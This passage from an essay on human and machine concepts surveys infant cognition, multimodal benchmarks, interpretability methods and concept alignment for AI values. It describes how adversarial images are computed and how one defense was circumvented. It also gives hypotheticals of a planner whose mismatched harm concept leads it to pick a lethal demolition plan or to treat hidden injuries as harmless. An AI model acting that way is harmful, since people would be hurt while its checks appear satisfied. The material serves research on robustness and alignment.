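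Children also help create what they see. Yu and his colleagues recorded the gaze of parents and toddlers as they looked at picture books together. The children's pointing did more than their parents' to organise attention and clarify what a word meant. In Yu's words, "our actions and interactions help create the right information to learn from". If babies are born with an interest in faces and moving things, as chicks seem to be, their cameras will record a lot of both. A network trained on the video then benefits from the baby's innate preferences without having any itself.

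In other ways the network has less to learn from than a baby. It can't touch anything or decide where to look, and it gets no signal showing which changes in the picture come from the child's own movements. The recordings also cover only a small part of each child's day. The data are therefore richer than a young infant's experience in some ways and poorer in others, and nobody knows how these differences balance out.

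### Whether what can be learned is learned

Even if the network's data matched the baby's perfectly, that wouldn't show that babies learn what the network learned. For example, a network could probably learn from video that partly hidden objects continue behind whatever covers them, but chicks can recognise such objects soon after hatching. Vallortigara asks why an animal would rely on slow and risky trial and error if evolution could provide the mechanism from the start. This is a fair point about things that are the same in every environment, such as the solidity of objects, but it applies less to things that vary, such as the appearance of one's mother.

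In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood compared chicks with neural networks. They raised chicks in chambers that contained a single object, then built virtual copies of the chambers and trained networks on what a chick would have seen there. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks did. The training data matched the animals' experience much more closely than in studies of children, because the researchers controlled everything the chicks saw. The result is good evidence that this kind of recognition can be learned from very little visual experience. It doesn't show whether chicks learn it in the same way, or whether they also have to learn that objects are solid and continue to exist when out of sight.

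The evidence from networks and from newborn animals therefore conflicts less than it may seem to. Results from networks have weakened the claim that a child's experience is too poor to teach her about depth, motion and the boundaries of objects. Controlled rearing is better evidence about what animals start with, and it supports Spelke's view for at least some parts of the object and place systems. Her case is weaker for abilities found only in older babies, who have had months to learn.

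### Core knowledge in multimodal models

If experience alone were enough, models with far more of it than any child might be expected to have the basics. To test this, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 models that take in both pictures and text on 1,503 questions about pictures and videos, covering 12 abilities. In one type of video, someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles several cups, and the model has to say where the ball is.

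People did well on all the abilities. The models did worse on those that Piaget's theory places early in childhood, such as object permanence, than on later ones such as mechanical reasoning. Increasing model size helped less with the early abilities than with the later ones, and sometimes not at all. Li and colleagues also altered the crucial detail in some pictures to change the right answer. The results suggested that larger models were relying on shortcuts rather than getting closer to understanding the concept.

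The division into early and late abilities is questionable. Li and colleagues put understanding what others want in Piaget's last stage, but babies react at six months when a hand reaches for a new goal. The models do relatively well on this ability, which doesn't fit a simple pattern in which they lack whatever babies have. Number, one of Spelke's six systems, isn't among the 12 abilities. The models also had to answer in words, and a model can carry information about a picture without using it in its answer.

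Three of the researchers who made the benchmark, Luo, Li and Deng, argue in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (2025) that the gap isn't permanent. They accept that current language models lack core knowledge but find no reason why their architecture couldn't acquire it. They propose training models on large numbers of artificial scenes based on psychological tests. Zhang and colleagues have since done something similar for object permanence with their 150 scene-generating programs. If this works, it will show that networks can learn these concepts, but from lessons designed by people who already had them.

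It isn't clear whether the models of 2026 have closed the gap, because Li and colleagues' results are from 2025 or earlier and models have improved a great deal since. Four open models tested in 2026 still scored at about chance on IntPhys 2, but they were not the strongest available. Newer benchmarks include *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares models with children on cognitive tasks, and *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive visual reasoning. The most useful check would be to test the strongest current models on both Li and colleagues' original questions and the altered pictures, since a higher score on the originals alone could come from better shortcuts.

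## Concepts that differ from human ones, and reading a network's internals

When Li and colleagues altered a picture in their benchmark, the right answer changed and people could see why. An attacker can also change a network's answer by altering a picture so slightly that people barely notice.

### Changes that people barely notice

In Kulveit's example, a network mistakes a slightly altered photograph of an apple for a toaster. To find such an alteration, an attacker can use the calculation that normally trains a network, but adjust the picture instead of the weights:

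*new picture = old picture − small step × direction in which the error for "toaster" grows fastest*

Researchers call the result of many such steps an adversarial image. They often cap the change at 8/255, so no colour value moves by more than 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, argue that adversarial images exist because the network has learned a slightly different way of classifying pictures from the one people use. The two ways agree on ordinary photographs and even on noisy ones, but an attacker can search for the places where they disagree. An image that fools one network often fools others with a different design, without fooling people to a comparable degree. Networks therefore seem to have converged partly on something that people don't share. (People aren't completely immune, since some adversarial images do mislead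 them if they only get a very brief look.)

Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that the problem comes partly from how networks receive images. A network usually gets one sharp, still picture, while a person's eyes move constantly and take in the same object at different levels of sharpness. So they trained networks on a stack of four copies of each picture, reduced to 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and then enlarged again, with random noise, shifts and changes of colour. They also combined predictions from several layers, having noticed that when an attack changes the last layer's classification from dog to car, the middle layers still mostly represent a dog.

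Under a standard set of attacks, a combination of three such networks correctly classified about 72% of pictures from ten classes and 48% from a hundred. The researchers then allowed much larger changes, of up to 128/255. The attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. It turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and spiky. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, Kulveit takes this as evidence that networks will form human-like visual concepts from internet pictures if their design makes them handle several scales at once.

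A later check makes this less convincing. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the random noise and the method of combining layers had mainly made it hard for attackers to work out how to change the picture. They designed their attack on a simpler version of the network, averaged over many samples of the noise, and then tested the original network on the resulting pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures that single networks still classified correctly.

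| | Ten classes | A hundred classes |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| Standard attacks | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Stronger attacks | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Some of the small changes that fooled the networks looked sensible, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others did not. The cloud and elephant examples show what happens when an attack has a lot of freedom, so they aren't evidence that the network responds to small changes the way people do.

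How sensible a change looks also depends on how the attacker searches for it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan got recognisable pictures from ordinary classifiers too, by combining coarse and fine patterns in each change. An ordinary classifier's concept of a volcano may therefore have more in common with ours than the usual noise-like attacks suggest, though it clearly also includes other things.

### The same output from a different structure

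An adversarial image produces a visible mistake, but two networks can have very different internal structures and still give effectively the same output for every possible input. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two such networks in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*.

Each network draws a single picture of a skull. It takes a pixel's position and returns that pixel's colour, so the finished picture is a complete record of its behaviour. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people "bred" pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from a set of 15 and getting new variations on them. Nobody was aiming for a skull. For the second network, the researchers started with the same layout and random weights, and trained it in the conventional way to reproduce the skull.

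Plotting a unit's activity at every pixel also produces a picture. In the bred network these pictures are symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network they form an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the face don't match until the final layer.

Changing one weight in the bred network might open the skull's mouth wider or make it wink, whereas almost any change in the trained network distorts the skull and breaks its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network has separate mechanisms for things that could share one, such as the two sides of a face, and entangled because changing one feature also disturbs others that should be independent.

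Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained network when they looked at directions that combine many units and changed many weights at once, which counts against the objection that the network is orderly along such directions. A more serious objection is that the comparison favours the bred network. People chose its ancestors, and probably liked pictures that varied in sensible ways, while the trained network was trained on one skull, which didn't require learning that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a unified structure. Their experiment shows that a network can produce the right output without an orderly structure, but it doesn't establish that large networks are disorderly.

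Their evidence about large models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, from 2020, could add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but not 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. If it had different machinery for stationery and birds, it didn't have a single concept of addition that it used across situations. GPT-4 got these sums right whatever the objects were. It might have acquired a single method or enough separate ones to cover every case, and we can't tell which from its correct answers.

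Evidence from inside networks is mixed. A network trained on moves from the board game Othello computed the state of the board with a large number of narrow rules, many of which apply only to particular squares. But the helix that some language models use to add numbers looks more like one general method. A good test would be to alter the helix and check whether sums about pencils and sums about chickens change in the same way.

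### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A network might also have a useful concept that people lack. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, is a good place to look because it learned entirely by playing against itself and is stronger than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched it for new concepts as follows:

1. Collect positions where two late versions of AlphaZero prefer different moves, since these are likely to be difficult.
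2. In each position, compare the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with worse sequences that it considered.
3. Find a direction *v* in a layer's activity for which *v · h* is at least as high throughout the chosen sequence as in the worse ones. (For plans that avoid something, it should be lower.) Prefer a *v* made up mostly of zeros.
4. Check whether the concept can be taught. Train an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate it, and see whether that version then chooses better moves in new positions of the same kind.
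5. Keep the concept only if patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games can reconstruct *v* better than patterns from human games can.

Step 4 eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and step 5 removed another 27.1% of those left.

Four grandmasters (Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave) then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each was given three or four concepts and first tried four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

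| Grandmaster | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

These percentages are 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. All four players improved, but the numbers are small and the later puzzles may have been easier. No grandmaster studied randomly selected AlphaZero moves for comparison, so the players may have picked up its general style rather than particular concepts. The researchers did make this comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random ones.

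It's also debatable whether people lacked these concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakens the enemy king, allowing a queen sacrifice several moves later. Schut and colleagues note that human players already know the trick of provoking a pawn. They suggest that AlphaZero differs largely in when it applies an idea, and that it gives less weight to the value of pieces and more to space and activity. The test in step 5 can't settle this, because it measures how AlphaZero's network responds to human games, not what grandmasters know. The study is decent evidence that a network can combine familiar ideas in ways that experts miss and can learn, but weaker evidence for entirely new concepts.

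### Splitting activity into features

All this makes it risky to assume that a network's activity will divide neatly into human concepts. Single units are a poor place to start, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of *features*. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, describe the standard form. It turns the activity *h* into a list of feature strengths *z*, none of them negative and most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity:

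*z = σ(W · h + b)*

*rebuilt h = z₁ × d₁ + z₂ × d₂ + … + constant*

Here *σ* is a simple function that sets most of the values to zero, and each *d* is one feature's direction. Training makes the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the original while keeping few features active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one thing, such as legal language or the name of a city.

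The autoencoder's features come without names, so a person, or more often a language model, reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it. To test the label, researchers give it to a language model with a mixture of new passages and ask which ones activate the feature. The label scores well if the model's guesses are mostly right.

A good score doesn't by itself show that a model has learned a concept, because features can have plausible labels even when the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that this happens with autoencoders trained on language models with random weights.

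A feature's label can also fit typical examples but fail on others. In 2024 David Chanin and colleagues described a problem they call feature absorption. A feature may seem to detect words that start with S, and respond to nearly all of them, but stay inactive for "short" because a more specific feature for that word already carries the information. Someone who checked only the passages that activate the feature most strongly would miss this. Similarly, the "animal" dimension in an image classifier also responded to cages. A better test would include passages that activate the feature weakly and passages that fit the label but leave the feature inactive.

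### Whether the same features come back

If features are real parts of a network, a second autoencoder trained on the same network should find them again. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using the same data but different random starting weights. They counted two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

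On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never, and the second group was smaller. The labels of the unstable features more often described surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the unstable features' labels and 32.0% of the stable features' labels.

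Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the network's activity in every run, so they weren't just noise, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. The individual features there reflect the autoencoder as much as the network. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible.

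These results concern a single network, but *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) compares several language models. It translates their activity into a common space and trains one autoencoder with 32,768 features on it. The shared autoencoder accounted for about 86% of the variation in four models and 89% in a fifth, OLMo, and kept 94–99% of the usefulness of autoencoders trained separately for each model. *SharedSAE* (2026) also proposes one set of features for several language models.

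The first of these projects also checked whether a shared feature responds to the same inputs in different models. For each of 590 candidate features, it listed the inputs that activated the feature most strongly in each model and compared the lists. The typical overlap was 0.57, measured as the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either. At that overlap, lists of equal length share nearly three quarters of their inputs.

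That is substantial agreement, and a better sign of shared concepts than a similarity score for the whole representation. But translating the features into a common space may have created some of the agreement, and the 590 candidates may not be typical of the 32,768 features. The models also probably learned from similar text, so we can conclude little from the result about whether people share these features.

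### From readable to used

Before an engineer can rely on a probe, she has to rule out that the probe did the work itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* for this. Suppose a probe can tell from a language model's activity whether a word is a noun or a verb. In the control task, the researcher assigns every word to a made-up category at random, so that "dog" might always be in category 3 and "run" in category 1. The model can't know these categories, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. The useful measure is

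*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

A probe's 95% score on nouns and verbs is reasonable evidence about the model if the probe scores only 60% on the made-up categories. If it scores 90% on those, the result is mostly evidence that the probe is good at memorising.

Even a highly selective probe can't show that the network uses the information, so researchers also need interventions. Schut and colleagues tried one with chess ideas that people already have names for. They shifted AlphaZero's activity towards the direction *v* for an idea:

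*new h = (1 − α) × h + α × β × (|h| / |v|) × v*

where *α* and *β* set the size of the shift. They then gave AlphaZero puzzles that call for that idea. Shifts could raise the number it solved, and the improvement was larger for directions that had done better at identifying the idea in new positions. This is better evidence than Alam's attempt to steer a video model's physics, because the measure was the move that AlphaZero chose, not a probe's score. The researchers report this test for familiar ideas, though, and not for the new concepts that they taught to the grandmasters.

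Gerasimov and colleagues intervened on GPT-2 by removing features. They replaced the model's activity with a rebuilt version that left some features out, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next word. Removing stable features did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, so the features that reappear also tend to matter more to the model's predictions.

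An intervention that works in one setting may still fail in another. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can be equivalent on ordinary data but behave differently when somebody intervenes on them. If a network is fractured as Kumar and colleagues fear, a researcher could find the direction for counting, change it, and see the network's count of pencils change as expected while its count of chickens stays the same. She would need to repeat the intervention across many kinds of objects before calling that direction the network's concept of number.

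### New words for machine concepts

A feature that passes these tests still needs a name. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) object to such names, arguing that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways and that a familiar word encourages researchers to stop looking for the differences. They propose inventing new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn.

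They also suggest a way to make such words. An engineer adds a word to a language model's vocabulary, keeps the model's weights fixed, and adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the new word until prompts containing it produce the kind of answer she wants. In one experiment, a model asked to guess a number from 1 to 9 nearly always gave 5 or 7. Adding a word trained to mean "varied" made its guesses much more diverse.

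The opposing view is that ordinary language is enough. People often extend their knowledge by combining old words into longer descriptions, and it's hard to see how anyone could understand a concept they can't describe. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may always be possible in principle, but think it would often be too clumsy to use. For example, we could say "a building that people live in" every time, but "house" is easier, and it lets us form "houseboat".

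In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. They then asked the model what each word meant, had a second model turn its replies into a plain English instruction, and used that instruction in place of the word. The table compares how far the words and the instructions moved the model from its normal behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

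| | New word | English description | Model's first one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 17 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 13 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 |
| Average of all seven | 92 | 83 | 25 |

The descriptions did nearly as well as the new words on average, which supports the view that existing language is mostly enough. But people had chosen all seven concepts in advance and could already describe them. A fairer test would use a concept not chosen for being easy to describe. The researchers came closest with a word for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when they gave the model five examples instead. They didn't compare the word with a description, so we don't know whether plain English would have worked.

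Familiar words can also mislead. One of the new words made the model, a small version of Google's Gemma, answer in a single sentence. When the researchers asked the model for synonyms, it gave "lack". When they then asked it for "a lack answer" to ordinary questions, its average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The effect was even stronger in Gemini, which had never seen the new word and whose median answer length fell from 37 sentences to 4. The two models apparently share a use of "lack" that most English speakers don't have, though they come from the same company and may have similar training data.

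A new word doesn't solve the problem of labels that fit only typical examples, since the model learns the word from examples too. Its main advantage is that people won't assume they already know what it means. For most concepts found so far, an English description is probably more useful, as long as somebody checks that it has the same effect on the model as the concept it describes. The grandmasters also learned AlphaZero's concepts without new words, by studying its moves.

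## Shared concepts and the specification of values

People rely on concepts like harm and consent when they tell an AI system what it may and may not do. It is much harder to check whether a model shares these concepts than whether it shares our idea of a short answer, which anyone can check by counting the sentences.

### From concepts to values

The argument that values depend on shared concepts runs roughly as follows:

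1. People state their values in concepts such as person, harm and consent.
2. A system can follow a value as meant only if its concepts pick out the same cases as people's do.
3. These cases include unusual ones, and a system that searches hard for the best plan tends to find them.
4. So a system can agree with people about every ordinary case and still break the rule they gave it.

In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues conclude that people and AI systems must align their concepts "before we can even attempt to align values".

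Premise 1 is plausible, but some values have no single set of cases for a system to match, because people disagree about how to apply them. *Convergence of abstractions*, an online research statement, points out that people mostly share concepts such as "cat" and "pain" but disagree about how "freedom" applies to a given situation.

Premise 2 is too strong. An anthropologist can respect a community's taboos without sharing them, as long as she can predict what would break them. A network could likewise have concepts that differ from ours and still have an accurate model of what people count as harm. That model would need to identify the right cases, and the network would need to use it when choosing what to do.

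### "Do not harm a person"

Suppose an engineer gives this rule to a planning system that learned about people from video, and its concept of a person is something with a human outline that moves as people do. Our own concept covers roughly any human being, whatever they look like.

| Case | A person to us? | A person to the system? |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian on a crossing | Yes | Yes |
| A parked car | No | No |
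| A shop mannequin on a moving trolley | No | Yes |
| Someone asleep under a pile of blankets | Yes | No |
| A child not yet born, who will drink from a river we pollute now | People disagree | No |

Nearly everything the system encounters will be like the first two cases, so tests on ordinary scenes would reveal no problem. The sleeper is the dangerous case, since the mannequin might only cause a needless stop.

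Now suppose the system has to demolish a building that looks empty. It compares a million plans to find the cheapest one that harms nobody according to its own concept of harm. In 100 of these plans, nobody searches the rooms first, and a person asleep under blankets dies. A system that picked a plan at random would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing one of these. But searching rooms costs money, so those 100 plans could easily be the cheapest. The system would then choose one of them every time, even though it doesn't aim to hurt anyone.

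The concept of harm depends on the concepts of consent and understanding. A surgeon's cut is usually not a harm if the patient consented to it, but the same cut without consent is an assault. Consent counts only if the patient understood what they were consenting to. A system with a slightly different concept of understanding would therefore also have different concepts of consent and harm.

Image classifiers give a small example of premise 3. Besides the apple that becomes a toaster, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that adjusting a picture to maximize a network's score for "apple" also moves the picture away from what people would call an apple.

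### Pointing at a concept

If human concepts are natural, in the sense that most capable learners arrive at them, a capable system will have them already. *Convergence of abstractions* suggests that engineers could then build "a relatively simpler optimization architecture" around the system's model of the world, which "points" at its representation of human values. In outline:

1. Train a network to predict the world until it has learned, among other things, what people are and what harms them.
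2. Find its representation of harm.
3. Build a planner that uses this representation to score every plan, and that prefers plans with less harm.

The same statement calls this "far from a sufficient plan for building safe superintelligences", but considers it a possible stage in a longer process.

Step 2 is harder than it looks because the same labelled examples can fit more than one concept. An engineer would probably search for the representation using examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. Those labels fit "someone gets hurt", but also "someone looking at this would say that a person gets hurt". The two concepts differ only when the injury is hidden or the observer is mistaken. This is another version of the "grue" problem, and a planner that used the second concept would score a concealed injury as no injury.

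Pointing an AI system to exactly the right concepts would not settle how to weigh them against each other. Two people can have the same concept of liberty and disagree about how much safety to give up for it. The things people care about could therefore be natural concepts even if there is no natural way to weigh them.

Kulveit applies his more cautious view of convergence to the concept of good. Some people take Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 3 as a sign that training can find a fairly general concept of good. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, he accepts that the human and AI concepts "may overlap and even agree in a very large number of directions", but he thinks the agreement could be partial and fragile, as it was with apples. In the pessimistic case, the concepts diverge when they become "load-bearing" and optimization is strong.

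If the model's concept of good is natural, handing more decisions to AI systems is more likely to go well, and retraining those systems towards narrower goals might even do damage. If the concept holds only under particular conditions, Kulveit finds more reinforcement learning (training by reward) after the initial training worrying and sees a case against handing over control. He writes that he doesn't know which is true.

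A reader of his post who is more sympathetic to natural abstractions also guesses that the human concept of "good" isn't one, but adds that it might still be natural for a system that has to predict humans. This is a decent reason for hope about language models, since most of their training is predicting what people write. However, a model that predicts people well will have learned what they call good, including their mistakes and excuses.

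### Having a concept and being moved by it

People use concepts to sort actions, but which actions they take depends on their motives. A successful con artist, for example, needs an excellent grasp of honesty, because he has to know what his victims will take as a sign of it. Another reader of Kulveit's post makes the same distinction with egoism and altruism. People have both concepts, although hardly anyone is completely egoistic or altruistic.

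Even if a probe finds that a network represents harm exactly as people do, this doesn't show whether the network avoids harm. Showing that the network uses the representation isn't enough either, because a system could use an accurate representation of harm to find plans that cause it. An engineer would have to check that the network becomes less likely to choose a plan when the plan's predicted harm goes up. The pointing proposal is meant to supply the motive to avoid harm separately, which is why it needs a planner as well as a concept.

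### What Alice knew about the buildings

One way to teach a program people's values is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the program observes someone's actions and infers which rewards would make those actions sensible, much as an inverse planner infers an agent's goal. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, show how this goes wrong when the program assumes that the person sees the situation as it does. For example, a pedestrian who doesn't know what a bike lane is might stand in one, and the program could infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

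In their main example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food place. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't realise that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. A standard program calculates

*P(rewards | path) ∝ P(path | rewards) × P(rewards)*

and assumes she knows every route. Rane and colleagues' program infers her view of the map at the same time:

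*P(rewards, view | path) ∝ P(path | rewards, view) × P(rewards, view)*

Suppose both programs initially assign equal probability to Alice preferring either place, and assume that she always goes to her favourite if she thinks she can reach it. After one trip to the fast-food place, the standard program assigns a probability of 1 to her preferring it. The second program starts with four equally likely combinations of preference and knowledge. The trip rules out only the one in which she prefers the bakery and knows the way, so the probability that she prefers the bakery falls from one half to one third. If she later goes to a bakery that she can reach by an ordinary street, the second program can assign a probability of 1 to her preferring it.

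Rane and colleagues tested this in three simple mazes. A simulated person who missed the shortcuts could reach the preferred goal in only one of them. The standard program confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the joint program inferred the right one. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% also got this case right, and 98% or 99% were right in the three easier cases. The joint program's inferences correlated 0.97 with people's, compared with 0.76 for the standard program's, but these correlations are based on only four cases.

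They also give an upper limit on how much this mistake can matter:

*gap ≤ D × R × γ / (1 − γ)²*

The gap is the difference in reward on the real task between a learner that models the person's view and one that doesn't. *D* measures how far the person's view of what actions do is from the truth, *R* is the largest possible reward, and *γ* is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The last factor is 90 if *γ* is 0.9 and 9,900 if it is 0.99, so the possible gap grows quickly as later rewards count for more. This is a worst case, and most mistakes will reduce the reward by far less.

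The experiment is good evidence that a system needs to consider how people see a situation, but weaker evidence about concepts. Alice knows what an unlocked building is and only lacks information about this one. The researchers also told the joint program which feature of the maze a person might miss, and they accept that real situations have countless such features. The joint program keeps an accurate map and a separate model of how Alice sees it, which supports the weaker version of premise 2, that a system has to represent people's concepts but needn't think in them.

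*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) also criticizes inverse reinforcement learning, but for reducing what someone values to a single scale. A person might value money mainly because it lets her spend time with her children. A program that learned only how much she values each might offer her a well-paid job that keeps her away from home.

### Learning from similar actions

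A robot that gets a telling-off for stealing candy should also stop stealing other things. Whether it does depends on which actions it represents as similar. In simplified form, a learner can estimate the value of a new action as

*estimated value = Σ similarity to known action × value of known action*

with the similarities adding up to 1. Suppose it knows that people give "steal some candy" 20 out of 100 for morality and "share a sandwich" 90, and it now considers "steal a sandwich". With human-like similarities of 0.8 to the theft and 0.2 to the sharing, the estimate is 34. A learner that pays more attention to the sandwich, with similarities of 0.3 and 0.7, gets 69 and would consider the theft fairly respectable.

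Andrea Wynn (not Karen Wynn of the doll experiments), Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this idea on a larger scale in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. People rated the morality of 50 actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and how similar the actions were to each other. The researchers also took similarity tables from 16 text-embedding models and four versions of GPT. They gave each table to a simple learning program, which had 1,000 turns to choose among 25 of the actions and received a noisy version of the chosen action's human morality rating each time. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback.

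In both phases, programs with more human-like tables chose better actions on average and fewer actions that people rated below 50. The pattern was similar for most of the ten values the researchers tried, including honesty and fairness. The exception was how difficult an action is, where a human-like table gave no significant advantage on new actions. When the program had to learn the number of characters in each description instead, human similarities were no longer the best choice. This control shows that human-like tables don't make every task easier.

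Wynn and colleagues also ran simulations, in which agreement with the correct table correlated between 0.65 and 0.75 with average reward. These add less, because the researchers computed the correct table from the moral scores themselves, so damaging it was bound to lower the reward. But the simulations did show that a poor match to human concepts can hurt learning, since below a certain level of agreement, a learner does worse than one that has no information about similarity and learns about each action separately.

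The researchers then had nine chat models, all now several generations old, play a text version of the game. The link almost disappeared in this version. A model's average reward had a correlation of 0.10 with how human-like its similarities were, and the number of immoral actions it took had a correlation of −0.16. Most of the models averaged less than one immoral action, so more human-like similarities could do little to lower the number. Wynn and colleagues attributed this to the models' extensive training to follow human preferences.

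This suggests that chat models can recognise ordinary wrongdoing, but both the hopeful and the cautious view predict that. The actions came from a single category of moral questions, and the ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States. The 25 new actions were much like the 25 old ones, and nobody had searched for actions on which a model and a person would disagree. The experiment therefore supports premise 2 for everyday cases but does not test premise 3.

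The models' choices don't show how they represent harm internally either. A model could have one representation of harm for judging stories and another for planning or writing code, as GPT-3 may have had for pencils and chickens. To find out, researchers would need to intervene in all of these settings and include strange cases like the sleeper under the blankets, preferably ones found by a program that searches for disagreement.

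### Helpers and hinderers

If moral concepts grow from something that all babies have, people's disagreements about values may be shallower than they seem. The main evidence for this began with *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007). In that study, babies of six and ten months watched one character push a climber up a hill and another push it down. Most babies then reached for the helper rather than the hinderer. They also chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer.

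The researchers, quoted by the science journalist Jason Goldman, argue that these choices share a crucial component with moral judgements because "they do not stem from infants' own experiences with the actors involved". Kiley Hamlin suggests in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* (2014) that parts of the human moral sense are built in, and that they evolved to support cooperation in groups.

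*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offers a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when the helper got it to the top, and babies may just have liked whichever character appeared with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments that compared the effects of bouncing and social cues, and concluded that the preference depends on whether the climber looks towards its goal. This would fit the evidence that babies understand goals, since helping makes sense only if the climber is trying to get somewhere.

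The bigger problem is that other laboratories have had trouble finding the preference at all. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin, but 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance. The ManyBabies consortium then repeated the hill experiment with hundreds of infants in dozens of laboratories. Its report, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, counts the result as evidence against the preference in this experiment and concludes that the effect is "weaker, absent, and/or develops later than previously estimated".

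Results from other scenes are more positive. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed babies a bear that kept dropping its ball. One rabbit always gave the ball back and another always ran off with it. When both rabbits reappeared, 22 of 24 babies looked longer at the helper, for an average of 10.1 seconds compared with 6.6. Woo and colleagues add that pooled estimates that include several failed replications still favour a preference for helpers. As with Wynn's dolls, unpublished failures could make these estimates too high, so a large replication of the ball experiment by independent laboratories would be more convincing.

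Even in this experiment the preference was easy to disrupt. Woo and colleagues had one rabbit behave the same way four times and then do the opposite once, while the other rabbit was consistently kind or consistently unkind. An adult would have little trouble recognising that a rabbit was mostly kind, but only 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more, and the analyses gave conflicting results on whether there was a preference. The babies also showed no sign of noticing the change. When the inconsistent action came first, there was no evidence of a preference.

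Geraci, Surian and colleagues report in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* that five-day-olds looked longer at videos of approaching or helping than at videos of avoiding or hindering. The difference appeared only when the characters interacted socially. Babies this young have had very little time to learn, but looking longer at a helpful event doesn't show that they think well of the helper.

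Babies might also understand helping without any moral concept. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* argues that babies treat helping as a sign that two characters are close. If so, a baby who sees a rabbit help a bear learns that the rabbit likes the bear, not that the rabbit is good. Woo and colleagues reply that infants in several studies expected a character to treat new individuals the same way, which suggests the infants were judging the character itself.

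Some babies may well therefore prefer helpers in some situations, but the failed replications remove much of the support for an early moral core that all humans share. The remaining evidence is mostly of a preference, and a baby can like the helpful rabbit without having a concept of good that covers kindness, fairness and honesty.

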